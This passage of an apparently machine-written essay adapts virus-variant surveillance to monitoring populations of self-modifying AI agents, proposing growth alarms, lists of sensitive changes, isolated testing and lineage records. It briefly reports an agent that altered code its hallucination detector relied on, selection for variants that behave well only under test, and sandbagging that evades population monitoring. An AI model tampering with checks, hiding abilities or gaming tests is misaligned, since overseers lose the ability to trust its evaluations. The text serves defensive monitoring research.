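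Virus surveillance is the closest model for using growth to choose what to test. *Early detection of emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants of interest for experimental evaluation* (Wallace, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a ranking that has helped laboratories choose virus variants every month since March 2021. The ranking adds two scores. One measures how widely and quickly a variant is spreading, and the other counts mutations at sites that matter for escaping antibodies, binding to human cells or other important functions.

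Omicron emerged in November 2021. In the data up to that month, it scored only 2 for spread and ranked 35th. Its functional score, which draws on knowledge of what the mutations do, was 36 and moved it up to fifth in the combined ranking. The four variants above it were all versions of Delta, which was already widespread. No Delta variant near the top had a functional score above 11, so Omicron would have ranked above them all on function alone.

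Growth became a more useful measure once several versions of Omicron had similar functional scores. The spread score of one version, BA.2, rose from 1 in January 2022 to 13 in February and 250 by the end of May. Wallace and colleagues don't report how many other variants scored 1 and then faded, so the false-alarm rate of such an early signal is unknown.

Other studies of early growth also have mixed results. *Genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 evolution by a centralised pipeline* found that in Austria, a variant's growth rate when it made up 5% or 10% of cases correlated strongly with the height of its peak seven to nine weeks later, though 5% of cases is already a lot. *Spatio-temporal surveillance and early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* warns that simple estimates are prone to error when a variant is new, because chance has a large effect on small numbers.

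The operator of an evolving AI system would therefore want a functional score as well as a growth rate. For coding agents, the score could flag changes to scoring code, permissions, network access or safety checks. Agent 114 changed code that the hallucination detector relied on, so such a rule could have flagged it before it had any descendants. The virus researchers could draw on experiments that had tried nearly every possible mutation in a key part of the virus. Nobody has comparable data for AI agents, so the operator would have to start with a rough list of changes to flag.

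A procedure based on these ideas might look like this:

1. Before the run, write down the intended scope, choose the capability tests, and list the changes that always require a test.
2. During the run, track the growth of each lineage and the number of new types. Set the alarm thresholds using earlier runs that turned out to be harmless.
3. Test the newest members of any lineage that triggers an alarm, every variant with a change on the list, and a random sample of the rest.
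4. Run the tests on isolated copies, and keep the results out of the score that guides the search.
5. If a variant shows a dangerous ability, pause the run, trace where the ability came from and test the variant's relatives.

The second step should use recent growth without a persistence filter, because the filter would bring back the week's delay. Recent growth is noisier, but here the extra false alarms only lead to extra tests.

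The random sample is the only way to find out how many dangerous variants the alarm misses, and it has to be large. If 200 randomly chosen variants all pass their tests, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged variants could still be dangerous (at 95% confidence).

Keeping the results out of the search matters because removing only the variants that fail would favour those that behave well during tests, as happened with Ofria's organisms. Some risk remains even with this precaution, because an operator who restarts the run from versions that passed is also selecting for versions that pass.

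### What the operator would have to record

Such a procedure needs a record of each variant's parent, the exact change from that parent, when the variant appeared, how many copies it had, its scores and its test results. The operator should also save the version of the environment and the scoring code, since a sudden change in growth may come from an update to either.

Records of rejected variants are useful too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording each update and how the system selected it, so that an investigator can tell whether many small choices add up to a drift away from safe behaviour. For example, a list of only the accepted variants would not show that a system repeatedly rejected the more cautious of two candidates.

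To save memory in MODES, Dolson and colleagues suggest deleting lineages without living descendants, as well as types that died out longer ago than the filter length. This is safe for calculating the metrics, but an operator investigating an incident may need those records and should move them to cheaper storage instead of deleting them.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers a checklist for AI agents that modify themselves. It includes a log that nobody can alter, saved versions marked as safe, safety tests before each change takes effect, and continuous checks for unusual actions or resource use. Under the checklist, a person should review any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits.

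Monitoring during training can take fairly little extra computing, about 9% for tracking a model's internal state according to *What Broke & Why*. Acting on the results can have greater drawbacks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that safeguards on self-modifying agents cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The checks made before an update agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. The safeguards made the system more cautious but no better at judging updates. Better tests of updates would probably help more than a more sensitive alarm.

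### Testing directly for named capabilities

AI developers already test for dangerous capabilities without measuring novelty. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

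The thresholds describe abilities. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. An operator can act on such a result because, unlike a rise in MODES novelty from 3 to 9, it identifies the danger and the safeguards that should follow.

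Direct tests are therefore better at establishing whether a known danger is present, but someone has to think of the danger and know how to test for it. OpenAI's framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has research categories for less understood risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these include autonomous replication, evasion of safety mechanisms, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

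Lineage growth might be useful for detecting autonomous replication, since an operator would be looking for unauthorised copies. It would be less useful for detecting sandbagging. An agent that hides an ability during tests may also refrain from using it in the monitored population, so the ability would not affect growth.

Novelty measures may also help to widen the range of tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), a language model repeatedly generates tasks to test what a model can do, and the system keeps only those that differ enough from earlier ones. When GPT-4o explored its own abilities this way, the tasks fell into 25 broad categories and revealed failures as well as abilities. An operator could use such a search to find dangers missing from the original list and then write proper tests for them.

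How much an alarm adds to direct testing depends largely on the number of variants. In a run of 150 agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, the operator could test every agent and would not need a novelty measure to choose among them. In a run with a million variants, ten-minute tests of all of them would take 100 machines more than two months. The operator would then have to choose which variants to test, and growth combined with a list of sensitive changes is a reasonable method to try. Before relying on it, the operator should check that it finds more of the dangerous variants than a random sample of the same size would.
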